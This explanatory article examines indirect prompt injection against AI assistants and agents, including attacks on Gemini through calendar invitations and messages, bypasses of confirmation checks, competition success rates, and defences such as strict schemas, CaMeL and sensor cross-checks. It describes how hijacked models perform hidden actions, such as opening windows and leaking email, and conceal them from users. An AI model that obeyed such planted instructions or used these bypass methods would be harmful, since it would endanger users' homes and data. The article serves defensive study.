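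Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive action once untrusted text has entered a conversation. This would also cover actions that injected instructions delay until a later turn. Users would have to confirm actions often, though, because almost any conversation about email or meetings contains text that someone else wrote.

### Fourteen attacks and a rating method from cars

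The study covers 14 attack scenarios in five classes.

| Class | Scenarios, with the study's risk rating |
|---|---|
| Misleading Gemini within one conversation | Offensive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Planting false long-term memories | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the tool that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Starting a different agent | Opening windows (critical), starting a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
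| Starting an app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video through Zoom (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a worm (critical) |

The paper argues that three of these attacks are possible but includes no new demonstrations of them. Phishing extends the spam attack, the case for disinformation relies on Rehberger's work, and the worm would combine the email leak with new messages to the victim's contacts.

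The researchers rated the risks with an adapted version of ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. An attack's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, and its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A grid combines the two into one rating.

The window attack scores 2.5 for likelihood, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The score is the average of six ratings: a laptop is enough (3), the attacker needs the skills of a computing graduate (2) and must know an email address (2), the attack can happen at any time (3), preparation takes less than a day (3), and the victim only has to do something ordinary (2). The researchers rated the impact as critical because someone could photograph the resident through the open window, and rated the danger of burglary one step lower, as severe.

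The paper reports that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of the 14 threats in that range, or 71%. The higher figure probably comes from counting the Zoom attack twice, giving 11 out of 15, since the paper's table lists it once for calendar invitations and once for email.

A more important limitation is that none of the six scores measures how often Gemini obeyed the instructions. The researchers showed that the attacks could work but gave no success rates. "Very likely" therefore means that an attack is easy to attempt and takes few resources.

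### What Google changed

The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five of them:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini responds.
- Extra instructions around the outside text remind the model to stick to the user's task.
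- Gemini doesn't load images from outside addresses, and it removes suspicious links.
- Some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, need the user's confirmation.
- A notice tells users when Google has stopped an attack.

According to the study, these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place during its tests. In a reply printed with the study, Google said it had extended confirmations to device control and to actions across apps, and had rerun the researchers' attacks, with many variations, to check the defences. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video.

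The most relevant defence for the window is to make Gemini ask the user for confirmation before opening it. Saying "thanks" would then no longer be enough to open the window, but this works only if the user understands what they are being asked to confirm.

### A "yes" to a question the user never heard

On 17 August 2025, the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported a new attack to Google. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the planted text arrived in an ordinary phone message, such as a WhatsApp, Slack or SMS message. Gemini read it when the user asked the voice assistant for their notifications.

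The old delayed trigger no longer worked, and Gemini refused every attempt. But if Gemini first asked whether to open the window and the user said "yes", the window opened. The researcher inferred that Google's new check compared the user's reply with the last thing Gemini had said.

The attacker therefore needed Gemini to ask the question without the user noticing. One method was to have Gemini ask it in a language the user didn't know and then ask a harmless question in English. Another was to put the question in the text of a link, which the voice assistant displayed but didn't read aloud. A driver might hear only an apology for an error and the question "are you there?", and say "yes". The check would then treat that "yes" as the answer to the hidden question.

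This check was better than the first one because it took into account what the user was replying to. But it relied on Gemini's own output as a record of what the user had been asked, and the attacker could influence that output. A confirmation with fixed wording, which ordinary software displays and the model can't edit, would be harder to fake.

The new attack could also do things the first one couldn't, such as saving a false memory or scheduling a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped it. Like the first attack, it had already been blocked when SafeBreach published its account in June 2026.

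The 2025 study predicted that defences would work better. It estimated that an attacker facing all its recommended measures would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. These requirements lowered the average likelihood score to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely". At 1.2, the study's grid would have rated opening the window as a high risk instead of a medium one.

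Google's defences differed from those in the estimate, so SafeBreach's result doesn't refute it. But SafeBreach got past Google's defences by trial and error, using a foreign language and a quirk in how Gemini reads links aloud. Specialists did the work, though they don't seem to have needed expensive equipment.

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* reported another attack that used calendar invitations. The security company Miggo had found the flaw, which could no longer be exploited by then. This time the instructions were in the invitation's description. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that Gemini created a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings. The attack didn't need an appliance or another app, because the calendar contained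 the private data and provided a way to leak it.

By April 2026, Google was describing indirect prompt injection as a problem you don't "solve" and move on from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). When Google learns of a new attack, it can quickly change central rules on confirmations, links and which tools may follow one another. It also generates variations of the attack, retrains its classifiers on some and tests the classifiers on the rest. Gavish says that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates.

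Users can also limit what an attack could reach. Kaspersky suggests disconnecting unneeded apps from Gemini and blocking its access to notifications. For example, someone who never opens windows by voice can disconnect the window controls without losing a feature they use.

### What 272,000 attempts measured

Better models might make these repairs less urgent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one large public test of this, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. For prizes totalling $40,000, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included home automation, email and coding. In one scenario, participants had to use a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

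An attack normally counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its answer to the user concealed this. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. OpenClaw's documentation describes every success as meeting both conditions, but seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from an opening round. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models had the lowest rates, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

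The conditions helped the attackers in some ways. They could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also had the companies switch off their extra filters, so the results apply to the models alone, not to complete products such as Gemini with Google's classifiers. Most models ran without "thinking", the reasoning a model can write out before it answers. Thinking may help somewhat, since 30% of a set of earlier successful attacks worked on Kimi K2 with it and 35% without it.

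In other ways the test was easier on the models. Each attack had to work within a single turn, so the competition didn't test delayed triggers. The success rate also counts any attempt not submitted for judging as a failure, even if it worked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is awkward for Google, which had said in June 2025 that training on attacks significantly improved the resistance of its Gemini 2.5 models. That claim may still be true if earlier versions were worse. In a rerun of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 16% worked on the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because some attacks were included on the basis that they had worked on the older one. There were at most 369 of these, too few to explain the whole gap.

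General ability alone doesn't seem to make a model much more resistant to attack. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on difficult science questions, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered about 85% of the questions correctly, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. How a company trains its models probably matters more.

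### From 0.5% to a working attack

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.005, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63

That is about 63%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, eight attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

Independence is doubtful here, partly because the 0.5% is an average over very different situations. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 counted scenarios and never in the other 24. Suppose they spread their attempts evenly, and the 13 were equally vulnerable while the rest were completely safe. The success rate in the vulnerable scenarios would then be about 1.4% per attempt, and 200 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. For a scenario picked at random, the chance would be about 33%, roughly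 half of what the simple calculation gives. The owner of an assistant usually can't tell which group it belongs to.

Repeated copies of the same message also aren't independent attempts. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works once is therefore likely to work again, while one that has failed many times will probably keep failing. Sending 200 copies of an invitation that doesn't work may add little to the attacker's chance of success.

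Attackers also copy methods that work. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, appeared in 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The rerun included 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time.

The 0.5% therefore mainly measures how hard it is to find a working attack, and is a much weaker measure of how reliably an attack works once found. This probably explains part of the contrast with Tenet's 9 successes in 10 against Claude Code, since Tenet was testing a finished attack while the competition counted every failed draft. The models and tasks also differed.

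The same problem affects tests of defences. OpenClaw cites published attack success rates above 80% against leading defences once the attacker adapts, but doesn't name the tests. Dziemian and colleagues cite similar work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Similarly, in SafeBreach's work on Gemini, Google's new check would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the old delayed trigger, but a different wording soon got past the check and opened the window.

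As with the coding agents, an attacker can test attacks in private, in this case on their own Google account, and send the victim only the invitation that works. The victim's calendar would show a single strange invitation, and Google's filters would have one chance to catch it.

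## Messages restricted to fixed fields and values

An invitation title can contain any sentence in any language, so Google has to keep retraining the classifiers that look for malicious ones. A schema allowlist avoids this retraining by accepting only fixed fields and values, so the sender cannot write free text. This works well for devices, which usually have only a few things to report. Researchers have also adapted the idea to agents that read emails and bug reports, where the restriction is a greater drawback.

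### A schema for "arrived home"

The arrival message from the owner's phone needs only four fields:

- "device": either "phone-a" or "phone-b"
- "event": "arrived_home", "left_home", "arrived_work" or "left_work"
- "observed_at": the time when the phone noticed the event, in one fixed format
- "sequence": a whole number from 1 to 999,999,999

A message must contain all four fields and nothing else. If the phone signs its messages, it puts the signature in a header, and the server verifies the signature before checking the fields.

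| Message | Server's response |
|---|---|
| device "phone-a", event "arrived_home", observed_at "2026-11-20T17:42:10Z", sequence 318 | Accepts it |
| The same, plus a field called "note" containing "Running late" | Rejects it, because the schema has no "note" field |
| The same as the first, but with the event "arrived_home and turn up the heating" | Rejects it, because this isn't one of the four event names |
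| The same as the first, but with the sequence number in quotation marks | Rejects it, because the value is text and not a number |

Once a message has passed, the server checks its time and sequence number against the server's records, as in the phone shortcut's replay check. The server then gives the model only the event name. A choice among four names carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, since a single letter of ordinary text usually takes up 8 bits.

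Someone with the phone's secret could send 100 messages and choose the event each time. Those choices could carry 200 bits, enough to encode 25 letters. But the model would receive only a list of 100 arrivals and departures, and would have to infer that the list was a code and then decipher it.

The other fields can carry more information. A nine-digit number can carry about 30 bits, which is a good reason not to pass it to a model that doesn't need it. If the model needs to know who has come home, the server can look up the device and supply the name the owner chose for it.

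### Why the server rejects bad messages instead of repairing them

Ordinary code has to check messages against the schema, because it can compare a value with a list of permitted names without interpreting the value as language. If the server used a model for this check, the model would have to read the message, and an instruction planted there could cause the model to approve it.

Repairing a message that is nearly right can change its meaning. For example, a program that searches the event field for a permitted name would turn "not arrived_home" into "arrived_home". Repairs can also leave two programs with different versions of the same message. If "event" appears twice, one program may use the first value and another the last, so the checker could approve "left_home" while the automation acts on "arrived_home".

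If an update to the shortcut adds a field, rejection blocks every arrival message until the owner changes the schema. But the owner will probably notice the dark hall, while a wrong repair to a message could go unnoticed for months.

If an agent reads the error log, the rejected text also needs to stay out of that log. Otherwise the text still reaches a model, as happened when Cloudflare's firewall logged the requests it had blocked. The server can record which rule the message broke without quoting the message.

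Field names need the same limits as values. Tenet's false error reports had part of the planted text in the names of extra data fields. A schema that allowed any extra field with a numeric value would still let a sender put text in the field's name. Identifiers are also easy to overlook, as OpenClaw's hook names showed. If "device" accepted any text, a sender could put a sentence there. With only two phones, a list of permitted identifiers is easy to keep. When there are thousands of possible values, such as the files in a code project, the server can number them and accept only a number.

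### A declared type that n8n didn't check

A schema helps only if code checks the message that arrives against it. The widely used workflow automation platform n8n had a serious flaw because one of its form handlers relied on what the sender had declared.

Web requests have a "Content-Type" header, in which the sender declares the format of the body. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) explains how n8n used this header to choose between two parsers, the programs that decode a request. For file uploads, one parser saved the file in a random location and recorded that location. For other formats, the second parser stored whatever data the sender supplied, so the sender could put their own data where the file record belonged.

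The n8n code that handled web forms treated every file record as if it came from the upload parser. A sender without an account could therefore declare a different format, write the record themselves, and make n8n copy a file of their choice from its own server into the workflow. In the demonstration, the form's uploads went into a company knowledge base, and Attias got the stolen files' contents by asking its chat assistant about them. The files contained enough information to log in as an administrator and run commands on the server.

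n8n's handler for chat messages already checked the declared format before using the file record, but the form handler didn't. According to Miggo, the repair added the same check wherever n8n processes uploads. A strict schema for the form would also have stopped the attack, because a visitor has no reason to send a file record at all.

The flaw, CVE-2026-21858, has the maximum severity score of 10.0, but it affects only certain form-based workflows, according to OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026). Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) specifies that the workflow must have a custom form that accepts file uploads. n8n released the fix on 18 November 2025. On 11 January 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation still counted 59,559 vulnerable servers on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top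 security issue*. Some of these servers may not have had such a form.

A similar mistake turned up in July 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-2x35-3fw4-9jr4* (2026) describes an n8n step for sending email that expected text in its message fields but didn't enforce this. If a field held another kind of value, the mail software could treat it as a file location and disclose the file. The attack required an unusual set-up in which an open webhook fed outside data straight into the body of an email.

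Programmers can easily mistake a type declaration for this check. In The Hacker News' *Critical n8n Flaw CVE-2026-25049 Enables System Command Execution via Malicious Workflows* (2026), Cris Staicu of Endor Labs explains that a third n8n flaw arose from this gap. The programming language TypeScript lets developers declare that a value is text, but it checks the declaration when it compiles the program, before any outside message arrives. An attacker could later supply a list or an object instead, and n8n's safety check didn't catch it.

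### Turning text into numbers and choices

A phone can report an event by picking one of four names, but a customer has to describe a software problem in their own words. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let one model read such text but restrict what it can pass on. They first titled their paper *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* and later renamed it *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*.

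Messages restricted to fixed fields and values build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't choose actions. A separate, privileged model chooses them without ever seeing the text. It receives the quarantined model's results only as opaque variables, which it can pass along but not read. This keeps planted instructions away from the privileged model, but also prevents it from basing any decision on what the text says.

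Jacob and colleagues relax this rule for four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. The quarantined model can combine these in lists and records, but everything else stays in the envelope. They tried the design on three agents.

The first agent shopped in a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products. The quarantined model scored each customer review on how much it supported the product and how relevant it was. The privileged model saw the median scores and the number of reviews. The defended agent bought the right product in 22.4% of 500 tasks, against 21.8% for the ordinary agent. A planted review falsely claiming that the product was illegal led the ordinary agent to avoid the product in 31.7% of cases and the defended agent in none.

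In the second test, an agent arranged meetings by email. The quarantined model turned each reply into a list of one-hour slots. The ordinary version of the agent succeeded 90% of the time and the defended version 91%. When the other person asked for the user's private calendar, the ordinary version leaked details in 63% of conversations, while the defended version leaked nothing.

Fixing software bugs was much harder. The quarantined model read the bug report and passed on a category such as "off-by-one bug", the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identified each file by a number, and ordinary code looked up the name. A planner that hadn't seen the report then wrote three repair plans. A judge that had seen the report chose one but could return only the plan's number, so a hijacked judge could pick the worst plan but couldn't write its own.

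The ordinary agent's repairs passed the tests on 68.3% of the 180 bugs, compared with 45.0% for the defended agent. The restriction reduced successful repairs by about a third, presumably because the details people put in bug reports don't fit into categories and line numbers. The planted instruction worked in 98.9% of the ordinary agent's runs and none of the defended agent's. The ordinary agent's rate is surprisingly high for GPT-5.2, which is much newer than most models in Gray Swan's competition, but the instruction only asked for an extra file, which a coding agent has little reason to refuse.

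Each test used a single fixed attack, so the three zero results are weak evidence. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the attacker's words cannot directly reach the privileged model.

The paper's claim that numbers can't convey an instruction is slightly too strong. The quarantined model controls how many code locations it lists, and a long enough list of line numbers could encode a sentence. The privileged model would have to decipher it unprompted, which seems unlikely. A developer can still easily rule this out by limiting the length of the list and rejecting line numbers beyond the end of the file.

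### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), allows free text but keeps track of where it came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
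2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When the program has to make sense of outside text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
4. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy for that tool.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a summary of some meeting notes to the project leader named in them. A sentence planted in the notes can't add a second email, because the privileged model wrote the program before the system opened the notes. But it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as the project leader's. The label on that address shows that it came from the notes and not from the user, so a policy can block the email or require approval.

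The design assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but Tallam and Miller object that attackers can trick people into pasting in harmful requests. Automated signals raise a different problem, because nobody makes a request when one arrives. The owner's saved instruction would have to serve as the request, much as a saved prompt does in a Claude Code routine, and the signal would count as outside data.

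### What CaMeL costs

Tallam and Miller quote an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Later tests have mostly given lower figures. In *CapLite* (2026), Xu, Liu and Nakayama ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, covers some inexpensive commercial models.

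| Models | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended and with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, undefended and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| 15 open-weight models (Xu and colleagues) | 59.4% and 24.9% | 16.7% and 0.14% |
| GPT-4o-mini (*AutoDojo*) | 66.7% and 26.3% | 52.4% and 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (*AutoDojo*) | 63.2% and 28.1% | 34.7% and 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (*AutoDojo*) | 77.2% and 52.6% | 8.7% and 1.8% |

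CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the assistant failed at most of its tasks, often because the small models couldn't write a working program. With one of them, 68% of attempts ended without a program that would run. Failed programs also raise the price, because the model can try up to ten times to repair each one. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 93,700 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) per task, against 28,000 without a defence.

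Better models probably lose fewer of their successes under CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini kept about two fifths of its successes, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini kept about two thirds. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the loss under their extended version tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest ones.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, in newly generated test cases, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL, 7.5% against a rival defence, PromptArmor, and 17.5% without a defence. PromptArmor completed 90% of its tasks and CaMeL only 27.5%. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only about 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the gap in task completion is far too large to be.

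PromptArmor may perform worse against an attacker who adapts to it, while CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For a task such as sorting newsletters, the more useful assistant still seems the better choice.

### Labels that get lost

Tracking origins works only while the labels stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but a planted database entry contained an instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

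The first two agents treated the entry as data and ignored its instruction. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent wrote a program with an extra step and emailed the data to the attacker. The text gained authority just by passing between parts of the system, as outside text did in OpenClaw's system notices.

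As a remedy, the researchers propose sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. They ran CaMeL without policies on tool calls, so the experiment tested only whether outsiders could change an agent's plan.

An assistant can also lose labels when it merges old notes in its memory. In a study cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the merged notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The label has to come from the code that fetched the text, because an attacker can write a false label into the text itself.

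Trust labels can also spread too far. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of any of its sources, one email from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted, and the assistant may then refuse to act on the parts that came from the owner's own notes.

Even perfect labels don't prevent some indirect leaks. Tallam and Miller describe a program that takes a secret number and requests a web page that many times. No request contains the secret, but whoever runs the website can count the requests. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

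### Rules that the model doesn't write

CaMeL needs a model that can write programs, and other defences need one that can write security rules. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, in which the model writes a policy for its own tool calls, with 15 models. Attacks got through on 14 of them. In two model families, the larger models let more attacks through, so a somewhat bigger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

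CapLite gets its rules from the tools' existing schemas. Before the model reads any outside text, it has to commit to every action that changes something. Code then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other key detail appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used only 17,100 tokens per task. But it completed just 28.1% of tasks without an attack, slightly more than CaMeL and less than half as many as the undefended models.

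The figure of zero covers only actions. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, and the researchers excluded attacks that only tried to insert a sentence into the assistant's answer.

The household schema is safer in this respect because a person writes it once, and it stays the same whichever model the owner uses. Writing a schema by hand is practical for four events but much less so for a company with hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller expect CaMeL's policies to become inconsistent and hard to check at that scale.

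### When the useful part is free text

The main objection to all these designs is that people put the useful part of a message in their own words. A support request or a bug report loses a lot of information when a program reduces it to categories.

One answer is to pass the text along without letting the privileged model read it. A delivery company's note could go straight to a screen in the hall, and the model would only choose where to display it. This works if the note is for a person, although the note can still mislead that person. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a related limit: even if the program fixes the recipient of an email in advance, text planted in a calendar can still change what the email says.

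Text hidden from the privileged model in an opaque variable may still reach it later. In the meeting scheduler, the meeting's description passes through such a variable into the user's calendar, which the privileged model can read. Unless something marks the description as outside text, the model could read a planted sentence when it arranges the next meeting.

Another approach is to allow a little free text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include three of the researchers behind the data-type design, criticises fixed types as too rigid for long tasks. It also criticises planning everything in advance, because a programmer often can't know the next step before seeing the result of the last one. In its design, an Explore Agent reads everything and follows the work of a Safe Agent, which has the tools but can't see outside text. At each step the Explore Agent may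 send a short hint. Code cuts off or blocks hints that are too long, and a detector looks for planted instructions.

Hu and colleagues report that this kept agents useful while preventing attacks. Its safety depends on their observation that attacks on the latest models tend to need long texts. That may be true of instructions that would look suspicious to a model, but "install the missing package" is only four words long and sounds like ordinary repair advice, as Tenet's false error reports did. A hijacked Explore Agent could also send a new hint at every step. A length limit makes an attack harder but still lets an attacker write instructions, which a list of four event names does not.

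The system can also ask the user, as CapLite does when an address appears only in an email. The test counted every such case as a failure because nobody was there to answer, so CapLite might do somewhat better in practice. But if the system asks often, people start approving requests without reading them. Tallam and Miller would let the assistant read freely, ask for a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and require strong approval for anything irreversible. Asking the user doesn't help with automations meant to run while the user is out.

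### A well-formed lie

Even this strict schema would accept an "arrived_home" message from a stolen phone. The research designs have the same weakness. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined model into passing on irrelevant information, though they consider this a different problem from prompt injection. A false bug report could direct the repair agent to the code that checks passwords and describe a sound rule there as "incorrect conditional logic". Every value would be valid, and the agent might weaken the rule while trying to fix it. In the shopping test, the median score protects against a few dishonest reviews but not against a seller who has written more than half of the reviews. CaMeL's labels would show that a claim came from an email, but not whether the claim was true.

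A strict schema makes it easy to list the false messages a stranger could send. If it allows only four event names, the owner can work out what the house would do if each one were false, whereas they can't foresee everything a stranger might write in free text. A false "arrived_work" might do nothing. A false "left_home" could turn off the heating while someone is in bed, and a false "arrived_home" could switch off the alarm.

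## Forged smart-home events and checks against other sensors

A false "arrived_home" message can pass both the schema and the signature check, so the server needs to compare it with a second source. The comparison works only if whatever made the first report false hasn't also affected the second source. Smart-home researchers worked on this problem before language models began controlling homes. One platform they studied let any app imitate a sensor.

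### An app that imitated a carbon monoxide detector

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. A hub connected the household's devices to the SmartThings cloud, which ran small programs called SmartApps. For each device, the cloud also ran a "device handler", which turned the device's signals into events such as "smoke detected". SmartApps could subscribe and respond to these events.

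The platform didn't restrict who could raise an event, and an app that received one couldn't check where it came from. Each event contained identifiers for the home's location, the hub and the device. Every app had the first two automatically. The device identifier was a random 128-bit number that every app with access to the device could read and pass on, so it could identify the device but couldn't prove which program had sent an event.

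In one test, the researchers used an alarm panel app from the SmartThings store that sounds a siren when a carbon monoxide detector reports gas. The owner gives this app access to the detectors and sirens. The researchers wrote a second app with no access to either and had it raise a false carbon monoxide event. SmartThings delivered the event as if it came from the detector, and the alarm panel sounded the siren. In another test, a single line of code falsely changed the home's "mode", which stopped an app that switches lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied.

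Both attacks required the owner to install a malicious app. SmartThings replied that its app approval process had kept the flaws from affecting any customers, and that it had already made several updates. But an owner might well have installed such an app. Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 SmartThings users about an app that monitors batteries. More than 70% were interested and would have given it access to a door lock, but only 14% realised that it could then steal the lock's codes.

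The study's demonstrations are evidence about a retired design of SmartThings, not the current platform. In *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022), Samsung announced the removal of SmartApps and device handlers written in Groovy, the programming language they had used until then, saying that the connected home was outgrowing the technology. SmartThings planned to shut down the remaining Groovy integrations on 31 December 2022.

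### Forging the message or fooling the sensor

The carbon monoxide detector worked correctly throughout the attack. If its handler had signed each event with a secret that other apps couldn't read, the alarm panel could have rejected the forged one. But a signature doesn't help if an attacker fools the sensor itself, because the real device then signs a false report.

A phone, for example, works out its location partly from satellite signals, which a nearby transmitter can imitate. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a civilian drone that attackers hijacked with false GPS signals. A phone's location may be harder to forge than a drone's, because the phone can also use nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts.

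Microphones can also pick up forged commands. An attacker can put a spoken command in a video, and a voice assistant in the room where it plays may treat it as a request from its owner. Some microphones also respond to light, so a laser whose brightness follows the sound wave of a recorded command can silently produce the same electrical signal as speech.

Xing and colleagues treat sensor spoofing as a physical attack on a sensor's data and prompt injection as a digital attack on a model's response. A command played on television doesn't fit neatly into either category. The microphone correctly records a real sound, but the words can still mislead the model, so a better microphone wouldn't solve the problem.

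### What an opening door does to a room

A door sensor is usually a magnetic switch that reports "opened" or "closed". When the door really opens, the light and air pressure in the room often change too. *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) presents Peeves, a system that checks for such changes before accepting a report.

They describe a house that unlocks its back door when it enters "home mode", which starts when the front door opens. An attacker who has taken over the front-door sensor can report a false opening and walk in at the back. Peeves would check the report like this:

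1. The front-door sensor reports "opened" at a certain time.
2. Peeves collects readings from other sensors in a short window around that time. The best window differs from sensor to sensor, and Peeves has worked it out beforehand.
3. From each sensor's readings it subtracts the average of the period just before, so that a change in the weather doesn't look like a door opening.
4. It summarises each window with five statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, sum and standard deviation.
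5. A classifier trained on earlier door openings turns these statistics into a score. Peeves accepts the report if the score is above a threshold.

The owner doesn't have to tell Peeves which sensors matter for which event. It rates each statistic by its relative mutual information:

RMI = (H(event) − H(event | statistic)) / H(event)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(event) is the uncertainty about whether the event happened, and H(event | statistic) is the uncertainty that remains once the statistic is known. An RMI of 100% means that no uncertainty remains, and Peeves ignores any statistic with an RMI of 40% or less. For the door opening, the best statistic from a magnetometer (a sensor for magnetic fields) reached 96%. Light reached 86%, sound level 80% and air pressure 75%.

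An air pressure sensor inside the fridge registered the office door closing, and every power meter in the room showed a voltage spike when somebody switched the ceiling light on or off. A home might therefore already have sensors that can check events they weren't designed to detect.

### Two weeks in an office

Birnbach and colleagues tested Peeves in an office where four people worked. They recorded data from 48 sensors for two weeks and logged 2,773 events of 22 types. They used the first day to choose the windows and statistics, then trained the classifier on half of the remaining data and tested it on the other half.

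The researchers tested Peeves on real recordings without sending any forged messages. They treated each second without an event as a moment when an attacker might have reported one, and calculated whether Peeves would have accepted the false report.

For 9 of the 22 event types, including doors opening and closing, Peeves accepted no forged events and rejected no real ones. The test data contained 179 door openings, so the true rate of wrongly rejected openings could still be up to about 1.7%. Peeves also made no errors on the coffee machine, but the machine was used only 20 times, so the true rate of wrongly rejected uses could be as high as 14%.

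The paper claims no false alarms and a detection rate above 99.9% for 15 event types. Its detailed results are slightly worse, with detection rates of 99.6% to 99.8% for three of the 15 when no real event is rejected. The other seven types did worse still. With the threshold set to catch 99.9% of false reports, Peeves also rejected these real events:

| Event | Real events wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
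| Radiator turned on | 1 of 19 |
| Window opened | 1 of 24 |
| Window shade lowered | 4 of 32 |
| Window shade raised | 5 of 33 |
| Window closed | 8 of 24 |
| Doorbell used | 15 of 27 |
| Radiator turned off | 21 of 21 |

Peeves couldn't verify that a radiator had been turned off. With the threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, it was wrong about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Radiators cool slowly, so there is probably little to measure in the first few seconds. The researchers think some of the other errors came from unusual events, such as someone opening a window by only an inch.

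Even with a detection rate of 99.9%, a false report would pass during about 86 of the 86,400 seconds in a day. A report sent at a random moment will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who can predict those seconds has a much better chance of success.

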